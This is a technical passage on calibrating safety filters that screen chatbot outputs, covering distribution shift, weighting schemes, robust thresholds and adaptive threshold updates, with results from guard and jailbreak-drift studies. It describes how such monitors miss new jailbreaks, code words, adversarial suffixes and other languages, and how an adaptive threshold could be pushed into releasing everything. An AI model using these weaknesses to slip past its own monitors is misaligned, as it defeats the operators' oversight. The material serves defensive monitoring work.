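Let Z₁, …, Zₙ be the calibration examples and Zₙ₊₁ the new item. These n + 1 items are exchangeable if reordering them never changes their joint distribution.

Independent draws from one distribution are always exchangeable, but exchangeable items need not be independent. Suppose an operator draws 200 outputs at random, without replacement, from a fixed pool of 1,000 unsafe ones. Each draw slightly changes the odds for the next, but every order is equally likely, so the first 199 can calibrate a filter for the last.

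Exchangeable items must all have the same distribution, which is hard to verify in practice (Correia and Louizos, 2025, *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*). But sharing a distribution does not make items exchangeable. Suppose a log has three outputs with the same distribution, where the second is always a copy of the first and the third is unrelated. The log is not exchangeable, because swapping the last two outputs would separate the copies. Real logs contain such copies whenever many users paste the same jailbreak.

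The rank argument uses only scores, so a miss-rate guarantee requires only that the scores of the unsafe calibration outputs and the next unsafe output be exchangeable. The guarantee still holds when traffic changes, as long as these scores remain exchangeable.

### Which guarantees survive a change

An operator with few examples of real attacks may calibrate on outputs that a red team provoked. The miss-rate guarantee then covers outputs from further attacks by the same red team, but not the unsafe outputs that ordinary users receive. Those may be easier to recognise, which would put the true miss rate below the target, or subtler, which could put it above. Guards can do far worse on unfamiliar text. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91% of prompts from public benchmarks but only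 34% of newly written ones. A limit on false alarms still holds if the operator calibrated it on ordinary users' safe outputs, because that calibration did not use the red team's prompts.

Updating the language model behind an output filter changes the outputs, so the filter's guarantees no longer hold for any category, even if the users and guard stay the same. A filter that scores only prompts keeps its guarantees if the labels also depend only on the prompt and users keep asking the same kinds of things. Smaller changes can matter too. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) calibrated models to abstain from multiple-choice questions they were likely to get wrong. After the prompt template changed, the error rate was 20.3%, above the 10% limit. Recalibration reduced it to 6.7%.

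When traffic arrives in a new language, a guarantee calibrated on English outputs still holds for English outputs but does not cover the new ones. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) reports that guards often perform worse outside English. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, found the highest scores in English, with an F1 of up to 98.6%, and warns that this level does not carry over to languages with little training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) cautions that English benchmarks cannot certify a guard's behaviour in other languages. An operator who sets a separate threshold for each language will at least notice that the new one has none, whereas a single threshold will be applied to it without warning.

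A change in the mix of categories does less damage. A filter that releases half of all privacy violations and catches all other unsafe outputs has an overall miss rate of 5% when privacy violations are 10% of unsafe outputs, and 20% when they are 40%. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 5% within each category prevents this, because the overall miss rate is a weighted average of the category rates and stays at or below 5% for any mix. The outputs within each category must still resemble those in the calibration set.

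The harm rate among released outputs has no such protection, because it depends on how common unsafe outputs are. A filter that misses 9% of unsafe outputs and blocks 2% of safe ones meets a 0.1% target when 1% of outputs are unsafe, but its harm rate rises to 0.28% when 3% are unsafe.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) draws the same distinction for AI agents, where hidden instructions can alter an argument of a tool call, such as the recipient of an email. The frequency of attacks affects the failure rate among all arguments, but not the rate among attacked arguments. Salem and colleagues report that in the multiple-choice experiments, a moderate change in the mix of question groups was enough for standard conformal risk control to exceed the error limit within a group in up to 47% of trials.

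### How much a shift can cost

Let P be the distribution of unsafe outputs at calibration and Q their distribution in use. The total variation distance between P and Q, ε, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. If ε is 5%, the probability of any event differs by at most five percentage points between P and Q.

Once the operator has drawn the calibration set, the threshold t is a fixed number, and "the output scores below t" is one such event. Therefore

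Q(score below t) ≤ P(score below t) + ε.

Averaged over calibration sets, the first term on the right is at most α by the usual guarantee, so the miss rate in use is at most α + ε. By the same step, a guarantee that holds for α at a given confidence level holds for α + ε at the same level.

With a target α of 1% and an ε of 5%, the guaranteed limit on the miss rate rises from 1% to 6%. The actual miss rate can come close to this limit. If 5% of unsafe outputs are now in a language in which the guard catches nothing, and the other 95% are as before, the miss rate can reach 0.95 × 1% + 5%, or 5.95%. Lowering α to 0.1% hardly helps, since it only reduces the limit to 5.1%.

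The harm rate among released outputs can rise more. Here ε must cover all outputs, safe and unsafe, so it includes any change in how common harm is. If the filter releases a share r of the new traffic, a similar calculation limits the harm rate to α + ε/r. With α = 1% and ε = 5% as before, a filter that releases half of all outputs could have a harm rate as high as 11%.

Total variation is often too pessimistic, because it covers every event, while a filter's errors depend only on which scores fall below a threshold. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) therefore replaces ε with the largest increase, across all thresholds, in the share of bad items that score below the threshold. For example, if one version of a guard gives only scores with an even last digit and the next gives only scores with an odd one, the total variation distance between their score distributions is 100%, even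 though the share below any threshold may barely have changed.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a finer bound that also covers calibration examples that depend on each other or come from different distributions. Let S be the list of all n + 1 scores, and let Sⁱ be the same list after the new score and the i-th calibration score trade places. Then

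extra error ≤ (1/(n + 1)) × the sum over i of d(S, Sⁱ),

where d is the total variation distance between the two lists' distributions. A swap that nobody could detect costs nothing. This is a much weaker demand than near-exchangeability. In a noisy series that drifts over time, a complete shuffle would be obvious, but a single swap may be almost undetectable.

If the scores are independent, d(S, Sⁱ) is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of the i-th score and the new score. Suppose three quarters of the calibration examples come from current traffic and a quarter come from an older model, whose score distribution is at a distance of 10% from the current one. The extra error is then at most a quarter of 19%, or about 4.8 percentage points. Giving the older examples less weight would lower this bound.

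The finer bound is sometimes larger than the simple one. When the data change abruptly from one distribution to another at a distance of 5%, the finer bound allows almost 9.75 points of extra error, while the simple argument allows five. The finer bound always stays below 100%, but a looser version for independent data, which drops the −dᵢ² term, can exceed 100%. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) gives an example in which the loss permitted by the looser version approaches 200%, while a bound based on the largest gap between cumulative distributions still supports 90% coverage.

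Comparing scores instead of texts makes the biggest practical difference. New slang, topics and formatting can make two sets of texts easy to tell apart, but if the guard doesn't use those features, its scores stay the same. Barber and colleagues show that a mild departure from exchangeability can cause only mild errors, but that nobody can tell in advance whether those errors will make a filter too lax or too strict.

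### Why unlabelled traffic cannot reveal the loss

An operator can easily monitor the scores of all new outputs, but the miss rate depends on the scores of the unsafe ones, and identifying those requires labels.

Suppose a filter misses one of the 100 unsafe outputs in a day's traffic. The next day's traffic is the same except for 50 additional outputs that contain an unfamiliar expression, and the guard gives them all low scores. If the expression is harmless, the miss rate is still 1%. If it is code for selling drugs, the filter has missed 51 of 150 unsafe outputs, or 34%, even though the texts and scores are the same.

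Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, turn this kind of example into a proof. They construct two possible worlds that have the same labelled calibration data and unlabelled traffic but need different thresholds for a category. Any method without new labels behaves identically in both worlds, so to be valid in both it must be more cautious than necessary in one. Collecting more unlabelled traffic does not help.

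The proof allows any relation between the old and new labels, but assumptions about that relation can rule out one of the worlds. For example, if only the mix of categories has changed, separate thresholds for each category remain valid without new labels. In a controlled test of this case, Han and colleagues found coverage close to the target in every category they compared.

Unlabelled traffic can still provide an upper bound on the loss of coverage. A classifier scores every possible label, so the true label's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores. Correia and Louizos use this range to bound the coverage gap averaged over all target levels, though they acknowledge that the bound can be loose. With only two labels, safe and unsafe, the range extends from the case where the guard is right about every output to the case where it is wrong about every output.

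Labeled outputs from the new traffic are more useful for recalibrating than for measuring the distance. Estimating the distribution of unsafe scores to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 15,000 unsafe outputs from that traffic, by the standard one-sided confidence band. Recalibrating from scratch for a 1% miss rate at the same confidence takes 299.

### Harms missing from the calibration set

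A category that nobody anticipated at calibration is an extreme case of distribution shift. *CP-POL + PPI* (Ngnie, 2026) studies classifiers whose calibration data contain only some of the labels that occur in deployment. Its method returns the usual prediction set of known labels, but if that set is empty and the item looks unusual enough, it returns the label "novel" instead.

If a share ν of items belongs to new categories and the novelty test catches a share τ of them, coverage is at least

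(1 − ν)(1 − α) + ντ.

For a filter, τ is the share of unsafe outputs in the new category that it blocks or escalates. If the target miss rate is 1%, 5% of unsafe outputs are in the new category, and the filter catches none of those (τ = 0), the upper bound on the overall miss rate is again 5.95%.

Ngnie proves that no method can guarantee a useful τ from the inputs alone. If outputs in the new category look exactly like known ones, a detector that flags a share q of known outputs also flags a share q of new ones. It is then wrong about q of the known outputs and 1 − q of the new ones. These two error rates add up to 100%, so at least one must be 50% or more.

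Although the guard can read the whole output, some harms depend on facts outside it. For example, a reply containing a home address reads the same whether the address is invented or belongs to someone in hiding.

New harms can be detected when they look different from known ones. If every new item has a novelty score above some level and known items rarely do, a threshold just below that level catches all the new items. A weaker condition is that high novelty scores are at least λ times as likely among new items as among known ones. With λ = 10 and a test that flags 1% of known items, Ngnie's formula guarantees detection of only about 9% of new ones.

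Many real harms share features with known ones. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) removed some risk topics from a guard's training data and then tested the guard on them. The only notable drop was for copyright violations, where accuracy fell to 62.2%. This is encouraging, but the researchers chose the missing topics from an existing list, and a harm that is on no list may share fewer features with known ones.

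Unlabelled traffic is sometimes enough to prove that new categories are present. Suppose 1% of known outputs have a novelty score above some level, but 4% of current traffic does. If the known outputs have not changed, a mixture calculation like Ngnie's implies that at least 3% of traffic comes from new categories. But if the share of high scores stays at 1%, new categories may still be present, because new harms with ordinary scores would not raise it.

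### When the filter changes its own traffic

A user whose request is blocked may rephrase it, give up, or learn which wording works. The traffic then depends on the filter, so deploying the filter changes the conditions under which an earlier calibration set was recorded. Ending a conversation at the first block prevents these reactions within that conversation, but users can still react in the next one.

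*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) analyses this kind of feedback in general. It assumes that changing the predictor by some distance shifts the data distribution by at most L times that distance in total variation. It seeks a guarantee at equilibrium, where retraining on the resulting data would leave the predictor unchanged.

If L is 1 or more, no method can use a finite sample to guarantee both coverage and informative prediction sets in all such situations. If L is below 1, a guarantee is possible, but the data needed for a given precision grow roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − L)². An L of 0.5 requires about four times as much data as an L of 0, and an L of 0.9 requires about 100 times as much.

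In their example, a bank lends to applicants whose credit scores are above a cut-off. Receiving a loan changes an applicant's chance of repaying, so moving the cut-off changes the data for everyone between the old cut-off and the new one. L is large if loans strongly affect repayment or many applicants score close to the cut-off.

Calibrating a final predictor on data collected while it is in use restores the guarantee for the traffic it produces. If the predictor is within a distance η of equilibrium, the loss at equilibrium is at most Lη. For a safety filter, this remedy is partly circular. In the paper's model, people respond to the predictor, which stays fixed during calibration, but users of a filter respond to what it blocks, so a new threshold can change the traffic again. The operator would have to recalibrate until the threshold settles, and the guarantee could be off by as much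 as the traffic changed in the last step. Mahrous and Di Pietro tested their theory on simulations and partly synthetic credit data, and an operator cannot determine L from a chatbot's logs.

### Measured losses

The best record of drift in attacks on chatbots is a dataset of 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign prompts from February to December 2023. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged, and its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. A shift can raise a fixed filter's error rate by at most the total variation distance between the old and new distributions, so the distance between the jailbreaks at the start and those at the end must have been at least about 5%.

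The drift was slow enough that weekly retraining on the detector's own labels kept the average miss rate at 0.3% with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, as good as retraining on human labels. But against two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak absent from the data, the retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the prompts that produced harmful answers. A separate monitor, which tested whether a suspected jailbreak also worked with other harmful requests, caught 51% and 79%.

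These figures apply to fairly simple attackers. Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers did not know about the detector, and they drew 3,000 of the jailbreaks from 76 templates according to the templates' popularity on a website. The pace of the drift therefore depends partly on how they modeled users' choice of jailbreaks.

The loss was smaller in the email experiment with a 1% target for false alarms. Bista and colleagues calibrated on legitimate emails from one public collection and tested on those from another. When they calibrated on Enron emails and tested on SpamAssassin emails, BERT's false alarm rate was 2.1%, while GPT-4o flagged none of the emails. In the opposite direction, GPT-4o's rate was 1.7%. Claude stayed within the target in both directions, at 0.6% and 0.8%.

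The worst error rate was only about twice the target, even though the collections are so easy to tell apart by their text that a bound based on the texts would have guaranteed almost nothing. GPT-4o's result probably also reflects its ten-level scores. Its false alarm rate on Enron emails was 0.1% when the calibration emails also came from Enron, and moving the threshold by a single level could explain the increase when they came from elsewhere.

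Larger losses are common when the task changes. In Kotte's tests, fixed thresholds exceeded their targets in 15 of 25 settings when the data came from a later part of a dataset, and in 14 of 16 runs when calibration and test data came from different datasets. Those 14 failures are weak evidence about calibration, because the models were wrong on at least 40% of the new items and the target was 10%.

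A model can also stay accurate and lose its guarantee completely. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calibrated language models on one collection of network traffic and tested them on another. Two of them still chose the right label 77–78% of the time, but their prediction sets, which were meant to contain the right label 90% of the time, never did. The models had become less confident, so even their top choice no longer passed the threshold. A filter that escalates every output with an empty set would have sent these cases to a reviewer, but a filter that relies on a single harm score releases more outputs when scores fall in general.

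Average coverage can even rise while coverage for one category falls sharply. Han and colleagues calibrated image and action classifiers under one set of conditions and tested them under another, with a 90% target. Each cell gives the result with a single threshold, then with a threshold for each class.

| Change between calibration and test | Overall coverage | Coverage of the worst class | Average set size |
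|---|---|---|---|
| Clip art to realistic images, 65 classes | 98.1% → 97.4% | 19.2% → 86.4% | 1.6 → 3.3 |
| Sketches to realistic images, 345 classes | 97.2% → 94.5% | 45.6% → 61.7% | 4.9 → 13.9 |
| Clean to corrupted images, 100 classes | 83.8% → 82.4% | 38.7% → 66.9% | 2.6 → 3.6 |
| Human actions from another dataset, 5 classes | 50.1% → 49.4% | 0.0% → 0.1% | 0.7 → 0.8 |

Separate thresholds helped the worst class in the three image tests, but they did not restore the guarantee because the images within each class had also changed. With sketches, they also lowered the average coverage of the weakest tenth of classes from 86.9% to 78.0%, while the prediction sets nearly tripled in size. Nobody could have predicted from the calibration thresholds alone which outcome would occur.

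## Reweighting and worst-case calibration for a known or bounded shift

After traffic changes, the most reliable fix is to label new outputs and recalibrate, but an operator can sometimes reuse the old labels. If the operator knows how the traffic has changed, they can give more weight to the calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. If they know only a limit on the size of the change, they can set the threshold for the worst case within that limit.

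### Weighted conformal prediction

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) extended conformal prediction to inputs whose distribution has changed. The method uses the density ratio w(x), which is how many times more common a text x is in the new traffic than at calibration. For example, if Spanish outputs grow from 20% to 60% of traffic and English outputs fall from 80% to 40%, with no other change, each Spanish output has a ratio of 3 and each English output has a ratio of 0.5.

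For a filter calibrated on unsafe outputs, the method works as follows:

1. Give each unsafe calibration output, and the new output, a weight equal to its density ratio.
2. Add up the weights of the calibration outputs that score at or below the new one, then add the new output's own weight.
3. Divide by the total weight of all the calibration outputs and the new one.
4. Release the new output if the result is at most α.

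If the new output x has score s and the calibration outputs X₁, …, Xₙ have scores S₁, …, Sₙ, the result of step 3 is a weighted p-value:

p = (w(x) + sum of w(Xᵢ) over all i with Sᵢ ≤ s) / (w(x) + sum of all w(Xᵢ)).

If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value. Multiplying all the weights by the same number does not change the p-value, so the operator needs to know the ratios only up to a constant factor.

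When the ratios are correct, the filter releases a new unsafe output with probability at most α, for a calibration set of any size. Suppose we have all n + 1 unsafe outputs but do not know which is the new one. Each is equally likely to be the new one if there is no shift, but under a shift, each output's probability is its share of the total weight. For example, an output with a ratio of 3 is six times as likely to be the new one as an output with a ratio of 0.5. The outputs with p-values of at most α together have at most a share α of the total weight, so the new output is one of them with probability at most α.

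The method assumes that any given text is as likely to be unsafe now as it was at calibration. The density ratio for unsafe outputs is then proportional to the ratio for all traffic, which the operator can estimate without labels. The assumption fails if the policy changes or a harmless phrase becomes code for something harmful.

The old and new traffic must also overlap. A text that could not have occurred at calibration has an infinite ratio, so its p-value is 1 and the filter blocks it. If traffic arrives in an entirely new language, the filter blocks all of it.

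### An example with five outputs

Suppose the calibration set has five unsafe outputs. Four are in English, with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and one is in Spanish, with a score of 0.3. With the ratios above, the English outputs weigh 0.5 each and the Spanish one weighs 3, for a total of 5. The table gives the p-value of a new output.

| Score of the new output | Without weights | New output in English | New output in Spanish |
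|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.2 | 1/6 = 17% | 0.5/5.5 = 9% | 3/8 = 38% |
| from 0.2 to just below 0.3 | 2/6 = 33% | 1/5.5 = 18% | 3.5/8 = 44% |
| from 0.3 to just below 0.5 | 3/6 = 50% | 4/5.5 = 73% | 6.5/8 = 81% |

With a target of 40%, about as strict as five examples allow here, the unweighted filter releases all outputs below 0.3. The weighted filter does the same for English but releases Spanish outputs only below 0.2. With a target of 30%, it would block every Spanish output, because the new output's own weight already makes up 38% of the total.

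The same limit applies to larger calibration sets. With 199 examples whose weights average 1, the filter has to block any output, whatever its score, if its ratio is above about 10.5 for a 5% target or about 2 for a 1% target.

Uneven weights also make the threshold less reliable, because a few examples largely determine it. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

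In the example this is 25/10, so the five outputs provide about as much information as 2.5 equally weighted ones.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. They created a shift by drawing some test points more often than others. With a 90% target, ordinary prediction intervals covered the true value 82.2% of the time, and weighted ones 90.8%. Coverage varied more between random splits of the data than without a shift. Running the ordinary method on unshifted data, with the calibration set cut to the effective sample size, produced nearly the same variation.

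### Estimating the weights

Operators seldom know the density ratio, but they can estimate it by training a second classifier to tell old texts from new ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of each and gives a text a 75% chance of being new, the estimated ratio is 75/25, or 3. In the wing experiment, estimated weights gave an average coverage of 91.0%, about as good as the true weights. But each measurement had only five features, whereas guards represent a text with hundreds or thousands of numbers.

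Leong tried the method on four safety classifiers with 300 calibration prompts, and the weights were useless for Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma and Text-Moderation. The separate classifier used to estimate the weights distinguished old prompts from new ones perfectly, so it gave every calibration prompt a near-zero probability of being new. Leong had limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10, so they all ended up at 0.1. Equal weights give the largest possible effective sample size, so that measure did not reveal the failure.

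A classifier can separate two small samples perfectly by memorising accidental differences. To check for this, Leong split unshifted prompts at random into "old" and "new" groups and trained the second classifier on Text-Moderation's representations. It was 94% accurate on its training prompts but no better than chance on others. An operator should therefore test such a classifier on held-out texts. If it does well there too, the old and new traffic differ, and they may overlap too little for weighting to work.

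Leong then compressed each representation to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. On a set of public jailbreak prompts, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard 3 and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma, against a target of 90%. The weights collapsed again for ShieldGemma at 64 numbers and for both guards at 128.

These gains are weak evidence that the weights corrected for the shift. All the calibration prompts were harmless and all the test prompts were harmful, so the labels changed along with the texts, and no weighting of harmless prompts can show how a guard scores harmful ones. Leong also did not measure the size of the prediction sets, and coverage rises if more sets contain both "safe" and "unsafe". Part of ShieldGemma's gain came from fixing the new prompt's weight at 1, a simplification in the method that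 had raised coverage to 76.5% even with the collapsed weights. Leong describes the procedure as a heuristic without a guarantee, and tested the compression on only one kind of shift.

The fourth classifier, a fine-tuned DeBERTa, needed no compression. Weighting raised its coverage from 39.5% to 78.5% on paraphrased harmful prompts, still well below 90%. Coverage rose by only two percentage points on prompts with suffixes optimised to fool the classifier.

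### A version for language models

In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) change the method so that extreme ratios cannot make prediction sets useless. They represent each prompt with 384 numbers and estimate the density ratios with a second classifier. They then replace the new prompt's weight with the largest weight in the calibration set, which gives one threshold for all new traffic.

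This change gives up the exact guarantee. Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α minus a gap, which is small if the calibration prompts with the most weight have nearly the same score distribution as the new ones. Nobody can measure that gap without labels from the new traffic. The change also removes a safeguard. Under the original method, an output unlike anything in the calibration set gets a large weight of its own and the filter blocks it, but with a single threshold, the filter releases it if the guard gives it a low score.

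They also prove that the substituted weight's share of the total is between 1/(N + 1) and 1/(√N + 1), where N is the effective sample size. If this share exceeds α, a filter must block everything. A 1% target therefore requires an effective sample of at least 99, the same minimum as for ordinary examples, and could require as many as 9,801.

Lin and colleagues tested 16 open language models on multiple-choice questions in 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another for all 272 ordered pairs. With a 90% coverage target, the standard method fell well short on some pairs for every model, and it fell short on more than half the pairs for several models. The weighted method raised every model's median coverage, with modestly larger prediction sets. It helped most where the standard method had done worst and changed little where coverage was already adequate. Some of the improvement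 may come simply from the larger sets, because uneven weights enlarge the sets even when they favour the wrong examples.

The method needs a batch of unlabelled prompts from the new traffic before it can set a threshold, so it suits a planned launch in a new market better than a sudden change. Lin and colleagues leave open-ended text to future work.

Estimating the density ratio is much easier when the operator knows what caused the shift. Tibshirani and colleagues point out that if a simple variable drives the change, and the distribution of texts at each value of that variable stays the same, the ratio depends only on that variable. If only the mix of languages has changed, for example, the operator can count the outputs in each language and needs no second classifier.

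### A changed mix of categories

The mix of safety categories can also change while the outputs within each category stay the same. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) weights each calibration example by its category's new share divided by its old share.

Suppose privacy violations grow from 10% to 40% of unsafe outputs. Each privacy violation then has a weight of 40/10, or 4, and every other unsafe output has a weight of 60/90, or 0.67. If 100 of 1,000 unsafe calibration outputs are privacy violations and they have the lowest scores, the ordinary rule with a 5% target lets the filter release 49 of them. The weighted rule allows only 11. Because the category of a new output is unknown, the weighted rule has to give it the largest possible weight, 4, so the weighted share with 11 releases is (4 + 11 × 4) / 1,004,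 or 4.8%.

The filter would still miss about 11% of privacy violations, because the weighting controls only the overall rate. Separate thresholds for each category avoid this and do not require knowing the new mix, so Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest them when calibration examples are plentiful.

The weights are more useful for rates that depend on how common harm is, and the operator can estimate the new mix without labels. If a guard misses 5% of unsafe outputs and flags 2% of safe ones, it flags 2.93% of all traffic when 1% of outputs are unsafe. If the flagged share rises to 4.79%, the share of unsafe outputs must have risen to

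(4.79% − 2%) / (95% − 2%) = 3%.

This is correct only if the guard's two error rates have stayed the same. If harm had not increased but the false alarm rate had risen from 2% to 3.9%, the guard would have flagged the same share.

The guarantee of Podkopaev and Ramdas is exact when the true ratios are known, but holds only in the limit of infinite data when they are estimated. In a test on wine quality ratings, coverage was close to its target with the true ratios and slightly lower with estimated ones.

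### Protection against every shift up to a given size

An operator who does not know how traffic will change can calibrate for the worst case. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) choose a threshold that works for every distribution within a stated distance, or radius, of the calibration distribution. One of their distances is the chi-squared divergence, which is half the average of (w − 1)² over the calibration distribution, where w is again the density ratio.

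They prove that the worst case depends only on the radius and the original error rate. For a filter that misses a share β of unsafe outputs at calibration, the highest miss rate within a chi-squared radius ρ is

β + √(2ρβ(1 − β)),

up to a maximum of 100%. The operator chooses β so that this equals the target, then calibrates for β in the usual way. The table shows the results for a 5% target. To give a sense of scale, its second column shows how much one category would have to grow to produce a shift of each size.

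| Radius ρ | A category with 10% of unsafe outputs grows to | Miss rate to calibrate for | Fewest unsafe examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 5% | 19 |
| 0.001 | 11.3% | 4.1% | 24 |
| 0.01 | 14.2% | 2.7% | 36 |
| 0.1 | 23.4% | 0.86% | 115 |
| 0.5 | 40% | 0.23% | 438 |

The threshold tightens quickly because the formula covers shifts that favour exactly the unsafe outputs the filter misses. Knowing the direction of a shift therefore helps a lot. The change in languages in the five-output example also has size 0.5. An operator who knows the ratios can keep the 5% target but loses about half of the effective sample. Without the ratios, the operator has to calibrate for 0.23%, which would probably block many more safe outputs.

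The operator has to choose the radius, but the calibration data do not show how much future traffic will differ. Cauchois and colleagues suggest finding large groups of validation examples on which the model does worst, and choosing a radius that would restore coverage if all traffic came from such groups. They call this well motivated but heuristic. A radius that is too small still limits the miss rate. If the operator allows for 0.01 and the real shift is 0.05, the miss rate is at most 7.8%.

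The chi-squared distance becomes infinite if the new traffic contains anything that could not have occurred at calibration, so no finite radius covers new kinds of text unless their scores could have occurred then. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by replacing the single radius with two limits. A share ρ of items may change in any way, and the scores of the rest may move by at most ε.

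For a filter, the worst-case miss rate at threshold t is then the share of unsafe outputs that originally scored below t + ε, plus ρ. To meet a 5% target with ρ = 2% and ε = 0.05, the operator calibrates for 3% and lowers the resulting threshold by 0.05. With 199 unsafe examples, this means taking the 6th smallest score instead of the 10th and subtracting 0.05. If ρ is 5% or more, the filter has to block everything, because it could miss all the items that changed freely.

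Aolaritei and colleagues also derive the limit on score changes from a limit on input changes, but only for scores that cannot jump when the input changes slightly. Guard scores are not guaranteed to meet this condition, since changing one word can turn a harmless sentence into a threat. An operator would do better to set ε directly, for example by measuring how much paraphrasing or reformatting unsafe outputs changes their scores.

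### Several known sources

An operator may instead have labelled data from several sources, such as a red team, ordinary users and an earlier product, without knowing which future traffic will resemble. In *Multi-Distribution Robust Conformal Prediction*, Yang and Jin (2026) calculate a separate p-value against each source and use the largest. For a filter with a single harm score, this means using the lowest source threshold. If the thresholds are 0.40, 0.32 and 0.15, the filter blocks everything that scores 0.15 or higher.

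The miss rate is then at most α for each source and, as with categories, for every mixture of sources, so the operator does not need to choose a radius. The target for each source stays at 5% even if traffic switches entirely from one source to another.

The drawback is that the hardest source determines the threshold for all sources. Yang and Jin mitigate this by training the scores to make the combined prediction sets small. In their experiments, these sets were much smaller than those from ordinary scores, and sometimes about as small as those for a single source.

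The outputs within a source can change, so new traffic may not be a mixture of the old sources. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) relaxes the mixture requirement to allow any distribution of inputs within the range covered by at least one source, provided that labels depend on inputs in the same way everywhere.

Neither approach covers a source that produces texts unlike any in the calibration data. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, note that Yang and Jin's method does not test whether prompts come from outside the known sources.

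## Adjusting and monitoring a filter after deployment

Reweighting and worst-case calibration both need some knowledge of how traffic will change. An operator who keeps labelling outputs after launch can adjust the threshold as errors appear, without that knowledge. Alternatively, the operator can leave the threshold fixed and monitor for signs that it has stopped working.

### Moving the threshold after each label

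In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) let the error rate behind the threshold change over time. For a filter with a target miss rate of α, let αₜ be the working level when the t-th unsafe output arrives. The filter uses the ordinary conformal threshold for αₜ. The operator then labels the output, sets errₜ to 1 if the filter released it and to 0 if the filter blocked it, and updates the level:

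αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

The step size γ controls how fast the filter reacts. With a 5% target and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.95 percentage points and each catch raises it by 0.05 points. It therefore takes 19 catches to offset one miss, which corresponds to a miss rate of exactly 5%.

The long-run guarantee comes from adding up the updates. Over n unsafe outputs, all the levels in between cancel:

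αₙ₊₁ − α₁ = γ(nα − number of misses).

Dividing by γn and rearranging gives

miss rate − α = (α₁ − αₙ₊₁) / (γn).

The level cannot move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0, the filter blocks everything, so it cannot miss and the level rises. Above 1, it releases everything, so every unsafe output is a miss and the level falls. Each update changes the level by less than γ, which keeps it between −γ and 1 + γ. Therefore

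|miss rate − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γn).

With a starting level of 0.05, a step size of 0.01 and 10,000 unsafe outputs, the right-hand side is 0.96/100, so the average miss rate is within about one percentage point of the target. The bound holds for any guard and any sequence of outputs, exchangeable or not. But if 1% of outputs are unsafe, finding 10,000 unsafe ones requires labelling about a million outputs.

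For a safety filter, the miss rate is a problem only when it is above the target, and the same equation puts a much tighter limit on this excess. Since αₙ₊₁ is at least −γ, the miss rate can exceed the target by at most (α₁ + γ)/(γn), or 0.06 points in the example.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method on daily stock market volatility, with a 90% coverage target and a step size of 0.005. They examined 12 stocks and plotted four for which a fixed level clearly failed. Prediction intervals with a fixed level often missed the true volatility of Fannie Mae, the American mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive intervals stayed close to 90% coverage over two-year windows.

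### What a correct average can hide

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes coverage on average over a stream as a weaker guarantee than the usual one. A filter could have an average miss rate of 5% by blocking everything for 19 days and releasing everything on the 20th, if each day had the same number of unsafe outputs. It would be useless for the first 19 days and dangerous on the 20th.

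The step size determines how violently the filter can swing. The table assumes a target and starting level of 5%.

| Step size | Drop in level after one miss | Misses in a row before the filter blocks everything | Largest possible excess over the target after 10,000 unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.095 points | 53 | 0.51 points |
| 0.01 | 0.95 points | 6 | 0.06 points |
| 0.1 | 9.5 points | 1 | 0.015 points |

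The largest step size gives the best bound but probably the worst filter. A single miss lowers the level from 5% to −4.5%, and the filter then blocks everything until at least nine more unsafe outputs have arrived. If 1% of outputs are unsafe, it blocks about 900 outputs, nearly all harmless. Gibbs and Candès warn that a large step size can make the method alternate between too cautious and too lax, although larger steps work better when conditions change quickly.

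The method also loosens the filter each time the filter catches an unsafe output. Suppose the next 1,900 unsafe outputs are so blatant that they score above every calibration example. With a step size of 0.01, the level rises from 5% to 100%, and the filter then releases everything. It could miss over 100 unsafe outputs in a row before the level fell back to zero, and the average miss rate over the whole period would still be about 5%.

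An operator can prevent this by capping the level at the target. A cap can only lower the level, so the proof of the upper limit still holds. The filter is then stricter than necessary when unsafe outputs become easier to recognise, which seems acceptable.

### Labels soon after each decision

The true volatility of the stock market is known a day later at no cost, but labels for a safety filter cost money. As Leong notes, they also usually do not arrive in real time, so a problem may go unnoticed for days or weeks. Until the label for a miss arrives, the level stays the same and the filter can repeat the mistake.

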